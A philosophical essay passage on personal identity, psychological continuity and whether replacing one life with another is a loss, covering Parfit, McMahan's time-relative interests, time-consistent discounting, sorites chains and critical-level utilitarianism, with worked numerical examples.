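Most theories that favour life extension assign a penalty to ending one life and starting another, but they do not explain what the penalty is for. The simplest explanation is that identity matters. When a newcomer takes over, the person who would have had the next 40 years no longer exists, and somebody else has them instead. Derek Parfit thought that survival is valuable because of the psychological relations that normally come with identity, not because of identity itself. McMahan agrees about identity, but thinks that these relations matter only when the same working brain sustains them.

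### Identity

If identity is what matters, the loss is all or nothing. A woman of 80 is the same person she was at 20, so she has lost nothing, even if she has changed her religion, her politics and all her friends.

It is hard to say what identity consists in without pointing to something that seems to matter more than identity does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Suppose surgeons move a woman's cerebrum into another body. The recipient wakes up with her memories and plans, while her old body lives on in a vegetative state. On the biological view, the woman is the organism in the vegetative state, and the recipient is someone else who wrongly believes she is that woman. Most people find this hard to believe. Eric Olson, who defends the biological view, answers that our practical concerns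 may depend on psychology even though identity depends on the organism. This answer may save the theory of identity, but anyone who accepts it can no longer say that identity is the important thing lost in replacement.

An account of identity based on psychological continuity fits our concerns better. But then we might as well care about the continuity itself.

### Parfit on what matters

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit uses an example in which one mind divides into two to argue that psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity, are what matter in survival. He defines continuity as something that either holds or does not. Connectedness comes in degrees, so a woman is more closely connected to herself next year than to herself at 90.

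This affects what it is rational to care about. Suppose she cares less about her old age because few of her present hopes, loves and ideals will survive until then. Critics would say that her old age is as much a part of her future as next year is. Parfit replies that this is true but irrelevant, because what matters will hold to a lesser degree. He thinks self-interest is less important than we suppose, but he does not claim that saving for old age is any less in her self-interest, since self-interest by definition gives equal weight to every part of a life. He also suggests that neglecting one's later selves may be morally questionable.

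The same reasoning leads Parfit to accept replicas. In his best-known case, a machine destroys a traveller's body on Earth and creates an exact copy on Mars. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he reports that some people regard this as merely the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller is making a terrible mistake because the person who wakes up on Mars is only a replica.

Parfit holds that facts about identity consist in facts about bodies, brains and psychology. There is no further fact, such as the presence of a soul, that the machine could fail to copy. The replica has the traveller's memories, character and intentions, and lacks only their usual cause, the continued existence of the brain. Parfit sees reason to accept any reliable cause in its place. He and the philosopher John Perry disagree about whether to call the replica the same person, but agree that replication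 is as good as survival.

Parfit (1987) describes being survived by a replica as about as good as ordinary survival, even when the original and the replica are plainly two people. In his Branch-Line Case, the scanner copies the traveller and leaves his body intact, but he will die of a heart attack a few days later. He can talk to his replica, who promises to look after his children and write the book he has planned.

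### Why McMahan wants the same brain

McMahan thinks the traveller has nothing to look forward to. The traveller might be glad that somebody will raise his children, but he has no reason to care about the replica's future the way he cares about his own. On McMahan's view, two mental states are psychologically connected only if they are states of the same functioning brain tissue.

McMahan also counts continuity of consciousness, which Parfit leaves out. This relation holds as long as the brain keeps its capacity for consciousness, even through periods of sleep. Suppose that someone erased your memories, beliefs, desires and character while your brain stayed conscious, and then tortured whoever was left. It seems reasonable to fear the torture, although no psychological connection would link you to the victim. McMahan thinks continuity of consciousness justifies fear of extreme suffering in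 the near future, but little or no concern about distant benefits. Parfit and Perry disagree. They think a continuing brain without psychological continuity does not preserve what matters.

The torture case supports only half of McMahan's view. If the fear is reasonable, a continuing brain is *enough* for some concern. But the case doesn't show that a continuing brain is *necessary*, which is the claim that rules out replicas. Someone could fear the torture and still be happy to travel by replica. To reject replicas, McMahan has to rely on the intuition that the traveller's prospects end with his brain, and Parfit does not share that intuition.

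The views compare as follows:

| Case | Loss if identity matters | Loss on Parfit's view | Loss on McMahan's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | None | None | None |
| Gradual change over decades | None | Partial | Partial |
| Erasure of a mind's contents in a working brain | Depends on the theory of identity | Total | Nearly total |
| Destruction followed by a replica | Total, if identity requires the same body or brain | Almost none | Total |
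| A similar stranger | Total | Total, if connections need a cause | Total |

Sleep is harmless on McMahan's view because the memories stay in the brain, whether or not anyone can call them to mind.

The condition on Parfit's verdict about strangers matters because McMahan reports that Parfit later told him no causal link was needed. Without that requirement, a y-person who happened to be exactly like an x-person would preserve what mattered to the x-person, even though the two were unconnected. A utility function based on this view would penalize replacement less the more similar the newcomer was.

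### Time-relative interests

McMahan builds his account of death on the idea that what matters comes in degrees. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, he explains that having an interest in something means having a stake in it, whether or not one is concerned about it. The strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely the person is now related to the future self who would receive it.

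McMahan gives no exact formula, but multiplying the two quantities illustrates the idea. Take a benefit of 50 units:

strong relation: 50 × 0.9 = 45

weak relation: 50 × 0.1 = 5

McMahan describes a treatment that cures a fatal disease but causes complete amnesia and a radical change of character. It does much of what replacement does, but the patient's brain survives. Suppose the patient would have 50 units of good life with the treatment, at a relation strength of 0.1, or 10 units without it, at a strength of 0.9. Multiplying welfare by strength gives a present interest of 5 with the treatment and 9 without it. Refusing the cure therefore serves that interest better, although the cure would provide 40 more units of welfare.

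The same discount weakens the case for very long lives. In Arrhenius's pure case, the x-people are 100 years old when their second century begins. If their ties to the future halved every 50 years, each would have a present interest of about 54 units in a century worth 100. They would still lose something by dying, but each further century would matter less to them.

### The worst time to die

On a more familiar account, which McMahan calls the Life Comparative Account, a death is worse the more good life the victim loses. This implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist, when the most life lies ahead. McMahan thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, about 22 to 28 weeks after conception, and he finds it hard to believe that dying then is a greater misfortune than dying as a teenager.

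Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, works through a choice between saving a newborn and saving a 20-year-old. Either would live to 60, with 10 units of welfare a year, so the newborn stands to lose 600 units and the 20-year-old 400. Thomas then supposes that the newborn has a full stake in the first three years, half a stake in the years from 3 to 15, and none in the years after that, while the 20-year-old has a full stake in everything to come:

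newborn: (30 × 1) + (120 × ½) + (450 × 0) = 90

20-year-old: 400 × 1 = 400

Now the 20-year-old's death is much worse.

In *Age and Death*, Millum (2015) thinks public priorities support this ranking. Many people believe we begin to exist at conception, and by a conservative estimate two in three products of conception die naturally before birth. If these deaths were as bad as those of adults, they would be a continuing catastrophe, yet governments spend very little on preventing miscarriage. Spending is only indirect evidence, because many people may not know how common miscarriage is. Ben Bradley suggests another explanation, that a fetus may suffer a great harm that matters less because the fetus has a lower moral status. Millum answers that we usually reason the other way, from how bad a harm is for someone to how much it matters morally.

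Millum also imagines a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memory, no idea of the future, and no beliefs, desires or personality. It is hard to see why dying and being replaced by a similar creature would matter to it. Singer based a similar conclusion about animals on their lack of desires. McMahan's account can support this conclusion without implying that teenagers have no stake in their own middle age, since they will keep much of their character and many of their memories.

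Discounting gives worse results for suffering. McMahan imagines a fetus that will die painlessly unless a doctor treats it. Treatment would bring a few weeks of mild pleasure, some neutral years, and then months of intense suffering before death. The fetus has almost no ties to that later time, so treatment is in its present interests, but McMahan thinks the doctor should not treat it. He therefore considers an asymmetric account. Later suffering counts in full however weak the ties, but the reason to provide a later benefit depends on their strength. Benefits can still compensate for suffering within a life, since otherwise there would be a reason to prevent nearly every fetus from living.

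### The Divergent Lives Problem

McMahan once thought that the interests a fetus would have later could explain why it is wrong to injure it. Injuring a fetus seems to frustrate those interests, whereas killing it prevents them from arising. He now thinks this explanation often fails.

Suppose a pregnant woman refuses folic acid and takes daily saunas, and her daughter is born with spina bifida, a spinal defect that the same child would otherwise not have had. The condition changes the course of the daughter's life from the beginning, and as an adult she has a career, a partner, children and friends she would not otherwise have had. Her life might contain 1,000 units of welfare where the healthy life would have contained 1,300, but she can reasonably prefer the life she has because almost everything she cares about belongs to it. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem.

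If he is right, numerical identity does not guarantee much of a common stake. The injured woman is the same person as the healthy woman she might have been, yet the healthy woman's life would be like a stranger's to her. McMahan concludes that the injury resembles choosing to create a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. Since the injury still seems seriously wrong, he infers that such a choice must be more seriously wrong than most people think.

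Utility functions face a problem here even when no mind ends. The injured woman's function ranks her actual life first, but in the history where she is healthy, she would rank the healthy life first. Each function is consistent, but anyone choosing on behalf of the fetus has to decide which to use before either set of preferences exists. Comparing lifetime welfare would settle the choice, 1,300 to 1,000, but that is the Life Comparative Account, which has unwelcome implications for early deaths.

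### When do moving interests stay consistent?

Even in a single history, a person's interests change as time passes. Let *r*(*k*, *t*) be the strength of the relation between a person at time *k* and the same person at a later time *t*, and let *w*ₜ be their welfare at *t*. Using the product formula, the value of the rest of the life from time *k* is

*V*ₖ = *r*(*k*, *k*)*w*ₖ + *r*(*k*, *k*+1)*w*ₖ₊₁ + …

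Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, studied agents that add up weighted rewards in this way. They proved that such an agent never changes its plans, whatever its environment, exactly when its later weights are a fixed multiple of its earlier ones. Here, that means

*r*(*k*, *t*) = *a*ₖ × *r*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onwards,

where *a*ₖ may depend on *k* but not on *t*. The weights can all rise or fall together as time passes, as long as the ratios between them stay the same.

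If the strength depends only on how far away the later time is, it must fall by the same proportion in every period. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) credits this result to the economist Robert Strotz. For example, suppose a woman can have 40 units of welfare in ten years or 60 units in twenty, and can change her mind after ten years:

| Relation strength after 10 and 20 years | Values now | Values ten years later |
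|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 40 × 0.5 = 20; 60 × 0.25 = 15 | 40 × 1 = 40; 60 × 0.5 = 30 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 20; 60 × 0.4 = 24 | 40; 30 |

In the first row she always prefers the 40 units. In the second, her ties weaken quickly and then level off, so she plans to wait for the 60 units but takes the 40 when the time comes.

Uneven change need not cause reversals. Suppose *r* measures the share of a mind that survives, and that the share surviving from time 1 to time *t* is the share surviving to *k* multiplied by the share of the mind at *k* that survives to *t*. Then *r*(*k*, *t*) = *r*(1, *t*)/*r*(1, *k*), which meets the condition even if the person changes a lot in some years and hardly at all in others. But real minds probably don't work this way, since a childhood memory may outlast every memory from last week. The newborn in Thomas's example clearly breaks the condition, because the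 newborn has zero stake in the adult years, the adult will have a full stake in them, and no multiple of zero is one.

Lattimore and Hutter describe an extreme case of inconsistency, in which an agent cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward of ½ now or ⅔ at the next step, and the reward keeps growing the longer it waits. At every step the agent plans to collect at the next one, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

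Broome raises a similar objection to McMahan. He imagines a woman who at 95 will remember a lot from when she was 30 but little from when she was 90. At 90 she can have a painful treatment that would let her live to 95. The treatment is in her interests at 30 but against her interests at 90, so at 30 she has reason to stop her later self from refusing it. McMahan replies that the case is impossible as described. Any memories from 30 that she has at 95 must also have been in her brain at 90, so her memory ties to 95 cannot be weaker at 90 than they were at 30. This reply answers Broome's example, but consistency requires fixed ratios, and the reversal in the second row of the table can occur without the kind of ties Broome described.

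McMahan does not mind if other examples succeed, and cites Parfit's case of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and expects to lose his ideals. The socialist signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to revoke it. He is deliberately frustrating an interest he will have later, and many readers do not find him irrational. Anyone who accepts such conflicts must give up on using a single utility function for a person's interests throughout life. The agent that protects whichever mind exists now had to give this up too.

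### From interests to a ranking of outcomes

Broome also objects that McMahan's account ranks lives in a circle. Suppose life A has welfare of 1, −1 and 4 in three successive periods, life B has 1 in each of three periods, and life C has 1 in a single period. By total welfare, A is better than B, and B is better than C. But somebody at the end of the first period of A might have a present interest in dying. If they are related to their later selves with strengths of 0.9 in the second period and 0.1 in the third, their future is worth (−1 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.1) = −0.5 to them now. So C seems better than A.

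McMahan answers that the comparisons do not form a cycle, because the last concerns an interest held at a particular time and the others concern the goodness of whole lives. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves his account unable to rank outcomes. He acknowledges that it measures the interests a death frustrates, not how much worse the death makes the world.

Anyone who wants a ranking has to choose when to measure people's interests. *Age and Death* discusses another of Broome's cases, in which a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in 30 years unless a doctor treats it now. The doctor can treat only one. The adult has the stronger interest today, but in 30 years the former newborn will have more life to lose and will be just as attached to it. Millum would measure each interest at the time of death, which favors treating the newborn and gives the same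 answer whenever the doctor asks. McMahan, however, denies that a person's ties at the moment of dying determine how strong their interest in avoiding that death is.

Another possibility is to add up the interests a person has at every moment, and Thomas's *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) examines how to do this. A simple sum would count a pleasure at 60 once for each earlier moment at which the person had a stake in it, so late pleasures would count many more times than early ones. Thomas warns that the moral verdicts usually associated with McMahan's account seem to form cycles when we compare options two at a time. If they do, no rule that simply maximises value can reproduce them all, although Thomas constructs a decision rule that does.

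### Is ordinary life already replacement?

In *What counts as death?*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that a person stops existing at every moment and a new one takes over, which he calls constant replacement. He thinks memory creates the illusion of being one continuous person. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they share his personality, relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would regard that as teleportation.

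In 1736 the philosopher Joseph Butler treated a similar idea as an absurd consequence of John Locke's theory of identity. He argued that if Locke were right, today's self would have no stake in what happens tomorrow, because another self would have taken its place. Karnofsky thinks that concern for future selves serves the same purpose as concern for oneself. He invites doubters to try believing in constant replacement for a week, and expects them to live much as before.

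Karnofsky supports the view by noting that his self of ten years ago feels like a different person. He infers that he is related to himself a minute from now in the same way, though the difference is much smaller. Parfit, whom Karnofsky cites as an ally, would resist this step because he thinks a changed person is still the same person unless continuity breaks, even if connectedness weakens. Karnofsky presents the view as how things feel to him and doesn't claim to have proved it.

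Someone who accepts that they are constantly being replaced cannot assign a fixed penalty to replacement. At 5 units per replacement and one replacement per second, the penalty for an hour of ordinary life would be 18,000 units. The penalty has to depend on what fails to carry over. Karnofsky does not much mind, for its own sake, whether his future selves exist, but he would mind the end of his projects and relationships. He can therefore object to a stranger taking his place even though he thinks nobody persists over time. He would have less reason to object if the stranger finished his work and looked after the people he loves.

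## Does caring about continuity commit one to valuing tiny differences?

If the loss from replacing a mind depends on how much of it fails to carry over, then losing even one faint memory might be a small loss. Most people would say that such a change doesn't matter, and that something is lost only when a different mind takes over. Philosophers test these two opinions with series of cases that lead from an unchanged mind to a different one in very small steps.

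### The chain

In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer retells the best-known chain, Parfit's Combined Spectrum. Derek walks into an operating room at 9:12, and somebody walks out at 9:13. There are a hundred switches, or a billion, and during that minute a scientist can flip any number of them. Each switch slightly weakens the psychological and physical relations between Derek and the person who walks out. That person is Derek if she flips only one switch, but if she flips them all, it is Greta, a different person.

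Suppose there are *N* switches, that welfare is the same however many she flips, and that a utility function scores Derek's survival *D* units above Greta's arrival. Let *u*(*i*) be the utility of the outcome in which she flips *i* switches. Then

*D* = [*u*(0) − *u*(1)] + [*u*(1) − *u*(2)] + … + [*u*(*N*−1) − *u*(*N*)]

because everything except *u*(0) and *u*(*N*) cancels. If each of the *N* brackets were smaller than *D*/*N*, they would add up to less than *D*. So at least one switch must make a difference of *D*/*N* or more. If *D* is 4 and there are 1,000 switches, some switch costs at least 0.004.

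Someone with a utility function therefore cannot be indifferent to every switch and still prefer Derek to Greta. If they were indifferent to every switch, every bracket would be zero, and so *D* would be zero too. The transitivity axiom covers indifference as well as preference, so a person who is indifferent at each step must be indifferent between Derek and Greta.

It does not follow that every small difference counts. These three utility functions all put Derek 4 units above Greta:

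| How the function falls | Switches that cost nothing | Largest loss from one switch |
|---|---|---|
| All at one switch | 999 | 4 |
| Evenly over the middle 200 switches | 800 | 0.02 |
| Evenly over all 1,000 switches | 0 | 0.004 |

Someone with the second function can ignore the loss of a few faint memories completely. What they can't do is ignore every switch.

The derivation also applies to things other than minds. A person who would rather have £1,000 than nothing must value at least one of the 100,000 pennies. Someone who holds the total view and thinks a long pleasant life is better than a short one must value some of the extra seconds. So a critic who holds the total view cannot object to valuing tiny differences as such. The critic must argue either that one switch makes far too much difference, or that a few cells and memories are the wrong sort of thing to make any difference.

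### Indifference with a threshold

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory of preference in which indifference need not be transitive. In his example, quoted by Suzuki (2010) in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is given 401 cups, starting with one cube, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, and is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) quotes Luce making the same point about weights. People cannot tell apart two weights that differ by a gram, so if indifference were transitive, they could never detect any difference in weight, however great.

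Luce called preferences of this kind semiorders. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when there are a function *u* and a positive threshold δ such that

the agent prefers *x* to *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ.

Suppose each switch lowers *u* by 0.004 and δ is 0.01. The agent is then indifferent to one switch or to two, which together lower *u* by 0.008, but objects to three, which lower it by 0.012. So the agent can prefer Derek to Greta without minding any single switch. Many people probably feel this way about such cases.

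The function *u* still falls by 0.004 at every switch, though, and the threshold only stops these falls from affecting a choice between neighbours. It is also unclear why there should be a threshold. The coffee drinker has one because she can't taste such small differences in sugar, and if the cups were labelled with their sugar content, she would have a reason to pick the less sugary of two neighbouring cups. That explanation doesn't apply in the operating room, where we know exactly how many switches the scientist has flipped.

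Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, doubts that even the drinker's perceptions are intransitive. He imagines a robot with a sensor that measures sugar in units of ten grains and may be off by a few grains. Two identical cups can produce readings one unit apart, so the robot reports a difference only when the readings are further apart than that. Its reports of equal sweetness are intransitive, but the readings themselves are ordinary numbers, which are transitively ordered. If our indifference to a single switch is like the robot's reports, it shows how coarse our judgements are, and the switch may still matter. There is even less reason to include a threshold in a moral ranking, because how good an outcome is does not depend on what anyone can detect.

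The usual money pump does not work on the threshold agent. As Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out, it applies only to cycles of strict preference, and this agent's preferences contain none. Mongin discusses an attempt by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson to extend the argument by replacing outcomes with lotteries. Suppose that a draw is equally likely to produce a red, white or blue ball, and that the colour determines how many switches the scientist flips:

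| Lottery | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| M | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| N | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The agent is indifferent between 0 and 2 switches and between 2 and 4, but prefers 0 to 4. Compared with M, lottery L gives a result the agent prefers if the ball is red, and makes no difference the agent cares about if it is white or blue. Under a principle called dominance, the agent should therefore prefer L to M. By the same reasoning it should prefer M to N, and N to L, which is a cycle. The agent can avoid the cycle by applying the threshold to expected utility, which is equal for all three lotteries because they offer the same results with the same chances. But then it has to reject dominance, and it is hard to see what is wrong with preferring a lottery that may turn out better and cannot turn out worse.

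Thresholds cause more trouble when welfare varies too. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) describes a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng: a threshold on one scale leads only to intransitive indifference, but separate thresholds on several scales can produce strict cycles. Suppose an agent ignores losses of continuity up to 0.01, notices any change in welfare above 0.001, and adds up whatever it notices. Every pair of switches reduces continuity by 0.008 and raises welfare by 0.005. The agent prefers 2 switches to 0 because it notices the gain but not the loss, and it prefers 4 to 2 for the same reason. But it prefers 0 to 4, because it notices a loss of 0.016 and a gain of only 0.010, so an ordinary money pump works on it. The agent could avoid the cycle by adding up continuity and welfare before applying the threshold, but then a tiny loss of continuity would count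 whenever it pushed the total over the threshold.

### Imprecise preferences

Someone might have no preference about a switch without being indifferent to it. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses a person who is choosing between careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer, and who reasonably declines to judge either at least as good as the other. The person's preferences can be interpreted as incomplete or as indeterminate, and the paper argues that the difference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

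Suppose that a set of 1,000 utility functions represents an agent's imprecise preferences, and that each function puts the whole drop of 4 units at a different switch. Every function assigns Derek a higher utility than Greta. Suppose also that each flip brings a benefit of 0.001. Flipping any given switch then raises utility on 999 functions and lowers it by almost 4 units on the other, so the agent has no settled preference. But after all 1,000 flips, the agent has gained 1 unit and lost 4 on every function, so it would have been better to leave the switches alone.

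Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences work in a similar way. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such arguments to defend completeness and all the other axioms of expected utility theory. An agent who looks ahead can avoid the loss by deciding to stop somewhere, although nothing about the next switch will seem to require stopping there. Imprecision may therefore be rational, but it does not help anyone who wants small differences not to count, because the derivation applies to every function in the set. In this example, each one drops by 4 at a single switch.

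### Indeterminate identity

Parfit thought there may be no answer to whether Derek survives in the middle of the spectrum. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023) summarises him as concluding that for some changes it is equally appropriate to say "yes", "no" or "yes and no". This need not be mysterious, because on Parfit's view there is just one possible outcome once the scientist has flipped 500 switches, in which certain relations hold to a certain degree. "Derek survived" and "Derek did not survive" are two descriptions of that outcome, much as we might call a medium-sized pile of sand a heap or not a heap.

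Pummer argues that we cannot treat every property in the same relaxed way. If doctors anaesthetise someone very gradually, it seems that at each moment there either is or isn't something it is like to be that person, even if nobody can tell when the change happens. He thinks the drop in value is similar, because "better" and "not better" are also different ways for things to be. A utility function has to give each outcome a number, even if the words we use to describe the outcomes have no exact boundaries.

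It may be indeterminate *where* the drop occurs. Pummer replies that this makes its location less arbitrary but leaves the drop as strange as before. He imagines a hundred worlds exactly alike in every natural respect, where ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. This would be no easier to believe if it were indeterminate which world was the exception. Similarly, Thornley notes that on a common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true however we make the vague words precise. Every way of making "the same life" precise puts the boundary at some switch, so it is true that there is a boundary, even if it isn't true of any particular switch that the boundary is there.

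Dorr and Hawthorne (2024), in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, accept that classical logic requires a first case of replacement, although nothing physical need change sharply there. They explain this by supposing that many objects occupy almost the same place as a person and end slightly earlier or later. Considered alongside the points where these objects end, the point where the person ends does not look special. But they also want to show that people have a moral status the other objects lack, so they evidently think a moral boundary can fall where there is no physical one. Parfit was less willing to allow this. In a passage Pummer quotes, he writes that if we draw the line arbitrarily, our choice cannot justify any claim about what matters.

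### Denying that the ends differ

On the total view, Derek and Greta are equally good if their welfare is equal, so *D* is zero and no switch has to matter. Some philosophers use chains of cases to argue for a conclusion of this sort. *The ethics of morphing* (Hare 2009) uses sequences in which people change smoothly into other people to defend trading one person's losses against another's gains. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Limits of Kindness* explains that each person in Hare's sequence is a counterpart of the one before (roughly, a way that person might have been) and is slightly better off. If we prefer the better-off version at every step, transitivity requires us to prefer the last person to the first, even if we love the first and the last has nothing in common with them.

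The premise that we should always prefer the better-off version is weaker than it looks. If each step adds 0.001 units of welfare but removes a little of what we love about the person, a loss worth 0.004 units, we should refuse the first step. Someone who cares about people who actually exist could instead accept the early steps and stop when the next person would be a counterpart of an actual person's counterpart but not of any actual person. Hare's chain is a serious problem only for people who want to protect their loved ones and also insist that a small difference never counts against a small benefit.

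One could instead keep all these judgements and give up transitivity. Larry Temkin thinks that chains trading off other kinds of value give us strong reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive. Pummer replies that we have strong independent reasons to reject the combinations of claims that conflict with transitivity. In any case, a ranking without transitivity has no utility function, so giving up transitivity would concede that a utility function cannot capture a concern for continuity.

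### Thornley's LifeTransformer

Critical-level utilitarianism provides an example of a sharp drop, because it deducts a fixed amount for each life. Thornley imagines a machine called the LifeTransformer, which stores all the information needed to create a new person, Leah. At setting 0, Emile walks in and comes out unchanged. At setting 1, the machine replaces a small cluster of his cells with cells like Leah's, and he may come out with a few of her beliefs and intentions. At setting 1,000, it replaces his entire brain and body, and the person who comes out is exactly like Leah.

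There are three outcomes. In Decent, Emile never enters the machine and has a life with a welfare of 6. In Great, he never enters it and has a life with a welfare of 8. In Composite, he lives a stretch worth 5 and then enters the machine, and whoever comes out lives a stretch worth 4. With a critical level of 4, the values are:

| Outcome | If Composite contains one life | If Composite contains two lives |
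|---|---|---|
| Decent | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Great | 8 − 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Composite | (5 + 4) − 4 = 5 | (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 |

There is clearly one life at setting 0, and there are clearly two at setting 1,000. If the number of lives is always definite, then there is one life at some setting *k* and two at *k* + 1. Composite falls from 5 to 1 between these settings, which takes it from the best of the three outcomes to the worst. Yet at *k* + 1 the machine replaces only a few more cells, and perhaps a few more faint memories, than at *k*. Thornley says that people go through changes like this every minute.

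The drop is less stark if we use a range of critical levels and call one outcome better than another only when it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 4, Composite is better than Great at *k*, and at *k* + 1 neither Composite nor Decent is better than the other. Lowering the critical level also makes the drop smaller. If the level is *c*, Composite is worth 9 − *c* with one life and 9 − 2*c* with two, so the drop is *c*. It disappears only when *c* is zero, which gives us the total view.

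### Should a sharp drop surprise us?

A defender can reply that whatever makes the difference between one life and two must matter a great deal, even if it is only a few severed synapses. Thornley accepts that this reasoning is valid but thinks we should instead doubt its premise that the number of lives matters so much, given how little it can take to end one life and begin another.

Many small differences have large effects, as Pummer's discussion of harmless cut-offs shows. A feather can tip a balanced scale and knock over a row of dominoes. Removing a brick from the middle of a building may bring the whole building down. In these cases the small difference causes many others, and together they add up to a large one. It would be much stranger if removing the topmost brick, and disturbing nothing else, turned the building into something radically different. Legal cut-offs are harmless too.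 A person who turns 18 gains the right to vote because a law attaches that right to that age, not because one day of growing up has such an effect on its own.

A defender who uses the brick as a model has to find something that collapses at *k* + 1. The LifeTransformer replaces the cells it removes, so the person who walks out is awake at every setting. Loss of consciousness would be a good candidate only if the missing cells made Emile's brain stop working. At most, Emile's remaining cells could no longer support consciousness without help from Leah's. That may decide whose life it is, but nothing else collapses as a result, so it looks more like removing the topmost brick.

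### The longevity penalty

Thornley's calculation assumes that when two stretches belong to one life, their welfare adds up. Many philosophers think a life can be better or worse than the sum of its parts, so a defender might try to remove the drop by denying this assumption.

To do so, Composite must be worth the same whether it contains one life or two. It is worth 1 with two lives. With one life it is worth *W* − 4, where *W* is the welfare of the whole life, so *W* would have to be 5. The two stretches are worth 5 and 4 separately, which means that joining them must cost 4 units. Thornley calls this cost a longevity penalty. To remove the drop in every such case, the penalty has to apply whenever anything extends a life:

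welfare of the whole = welfare of the earlier stretch + welfare of the later stretch − 4

Even a moment counts as a stretch of life. If each moment is worth *m* on its own, a life of *n* moments has welfare *nm* − 4(*n* − 1), so an extra moment improves the life only if *m* is more than 4. Someone whose next moment would be pleasant but worth less than 4 would be better off dying immediately. Few people who adopted a critical level because they wanted to prolong lives will accept this.

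It does not even work for views with a range of critical levels. If *W* is 5, then at a critical level of zero, Composite is worth 5 with one life and 9 with two, so its value jumps up at *k* + 1 instead of dropping as before.

### Discounts by degree

A more natural solution is to increase the deduction gradually. At setting 1 the machine changes very little, so we deduct 0.004 from the welfare of the person who comes out. At setting 2 we deduct 0.008, and so on up to the full 4 units at setting 1,000. If *d* is the deduction, Composite is worth (5 − 4) + (4 − *d*) = 5 − *d*:

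| Setting | Deduction | Value of Composite | Compared with Great (4) and Decent (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Better than both |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | Equal to Great |
| 500 | 2 | 3 | Between the two |
| 750 | 3 | 2 | Equal to Decent |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | Worse than both |

The ranking changes twice, but only where the outcomes are almost equally good, so no single setting makes much difference.

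Thornley mentions two justifications for such a scale. The first is David Lewis's view that claims about identity can be true to a degree. The second is that the deduction could depend on something that already comes in degrees, such as psychological connectedness. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, uses a spectrum of surgeries to argue for the second approach. In the middle of the spectrum, you seem to have only part of what matters in survival, but identity cannot hold in part. He also criticises the threshold in Parfit's definition of strong connectedness, which requires at least half the direct connections that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life. A cut-off might make sense in a theory of identity, because identity is all or nothing, but makes less sense in a theory of what matters.

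So the chain should not trouble people who already think that ties to the future can be strong or weak, because they never claimed that small changes were worth exactly nothing. If a woman cares less about her life at 90 than about her life next year, her concern must fall off somewhere in between, and it isn't puzzling that it does so gradually.

People who value continuity still have to decide how to treat ordinary change. If losing a few cells in the machine lowers utility by 0.004 units, it is hard to see why losing them at home should not. Deducting 0.004 every minute would come to more than 2,000 units a year, which is absurd. A defender could count only lasting losses. If 1% of a person's mind disappears for good each year, and losing all of it lowers utility by 4 units, the deduction is 0.04 a year, or 3.2 over 80 years. That deduction is modest, but the rule would also penalise people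 for outgrowing prejudices and losing bad habits, unless we could separate improvement from loss.

### Tutankhamun's tastes

Thornley's main objection to discounts by degree is that they can make the value of our choices depend on ancient history. Mina, the scientist who can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun or a new person called Bukayo, is a good example. Suppose the king's ancient life had a welfare of 10, the duplicate's life would have 9 and Bukayo's would have 10. With a critical level of 4, and a deduction of *d* for the duplicate, the totals are

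creating Bukayo: (10 − 4) + (10 − 4) = 12

creating the duplicate: (10 − 4) + (9 − *d*) = 15 − *d*

so Mina should create the duplicate if *d* is less than 3. The size of *d* depends on how closely the duplicate resembles the king, and Mina may have to study his memories and desires before she can tell which outcome is better. Conceivably it could depend on whether he liked honey.

This is awkward because people who favour critical levels often criticise average utilitarianism on the same grounds. To find out whether an extra life would raise the average, we might need to know how many ancient Egyptians lived and how happy they were. Critical-level views were supposed to avoid the need for such research.

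Defenders can answer that this kind of research is different, because creating a duplicate who closely resembles Tutankhamun is rather like bringing someone back from the dead, and it is not absurd to think that better than creating a stranger. The honey example is also less damaging than it sounds. A single taste could change which outcome is better only if *d* were already very close to 3, and the two outcomes would then be so nearly equal that a mistake would hardly matter. In Thornley's better example, Tutankhamun's life contained only mild, uniform pleasure, and the duplicate's would too. There are no projects to resume and no wishes to fulfil, so it is hard to see why resemblance should matter. A defender who cares about connectedness could agree, because such a mind contains very little to connect.

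Connectedness requires more than resemblance if its links have to be causal, as Parfit originally thought. The duplicate's memories would come from Mina's information about the king, which presumably comes in some way from the king himself. Whether this is the right sort of cause is a question of degree, so a causal requirement changes what Mina has to investigate but doesn't remove the need to investigate.

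### Lives as fires

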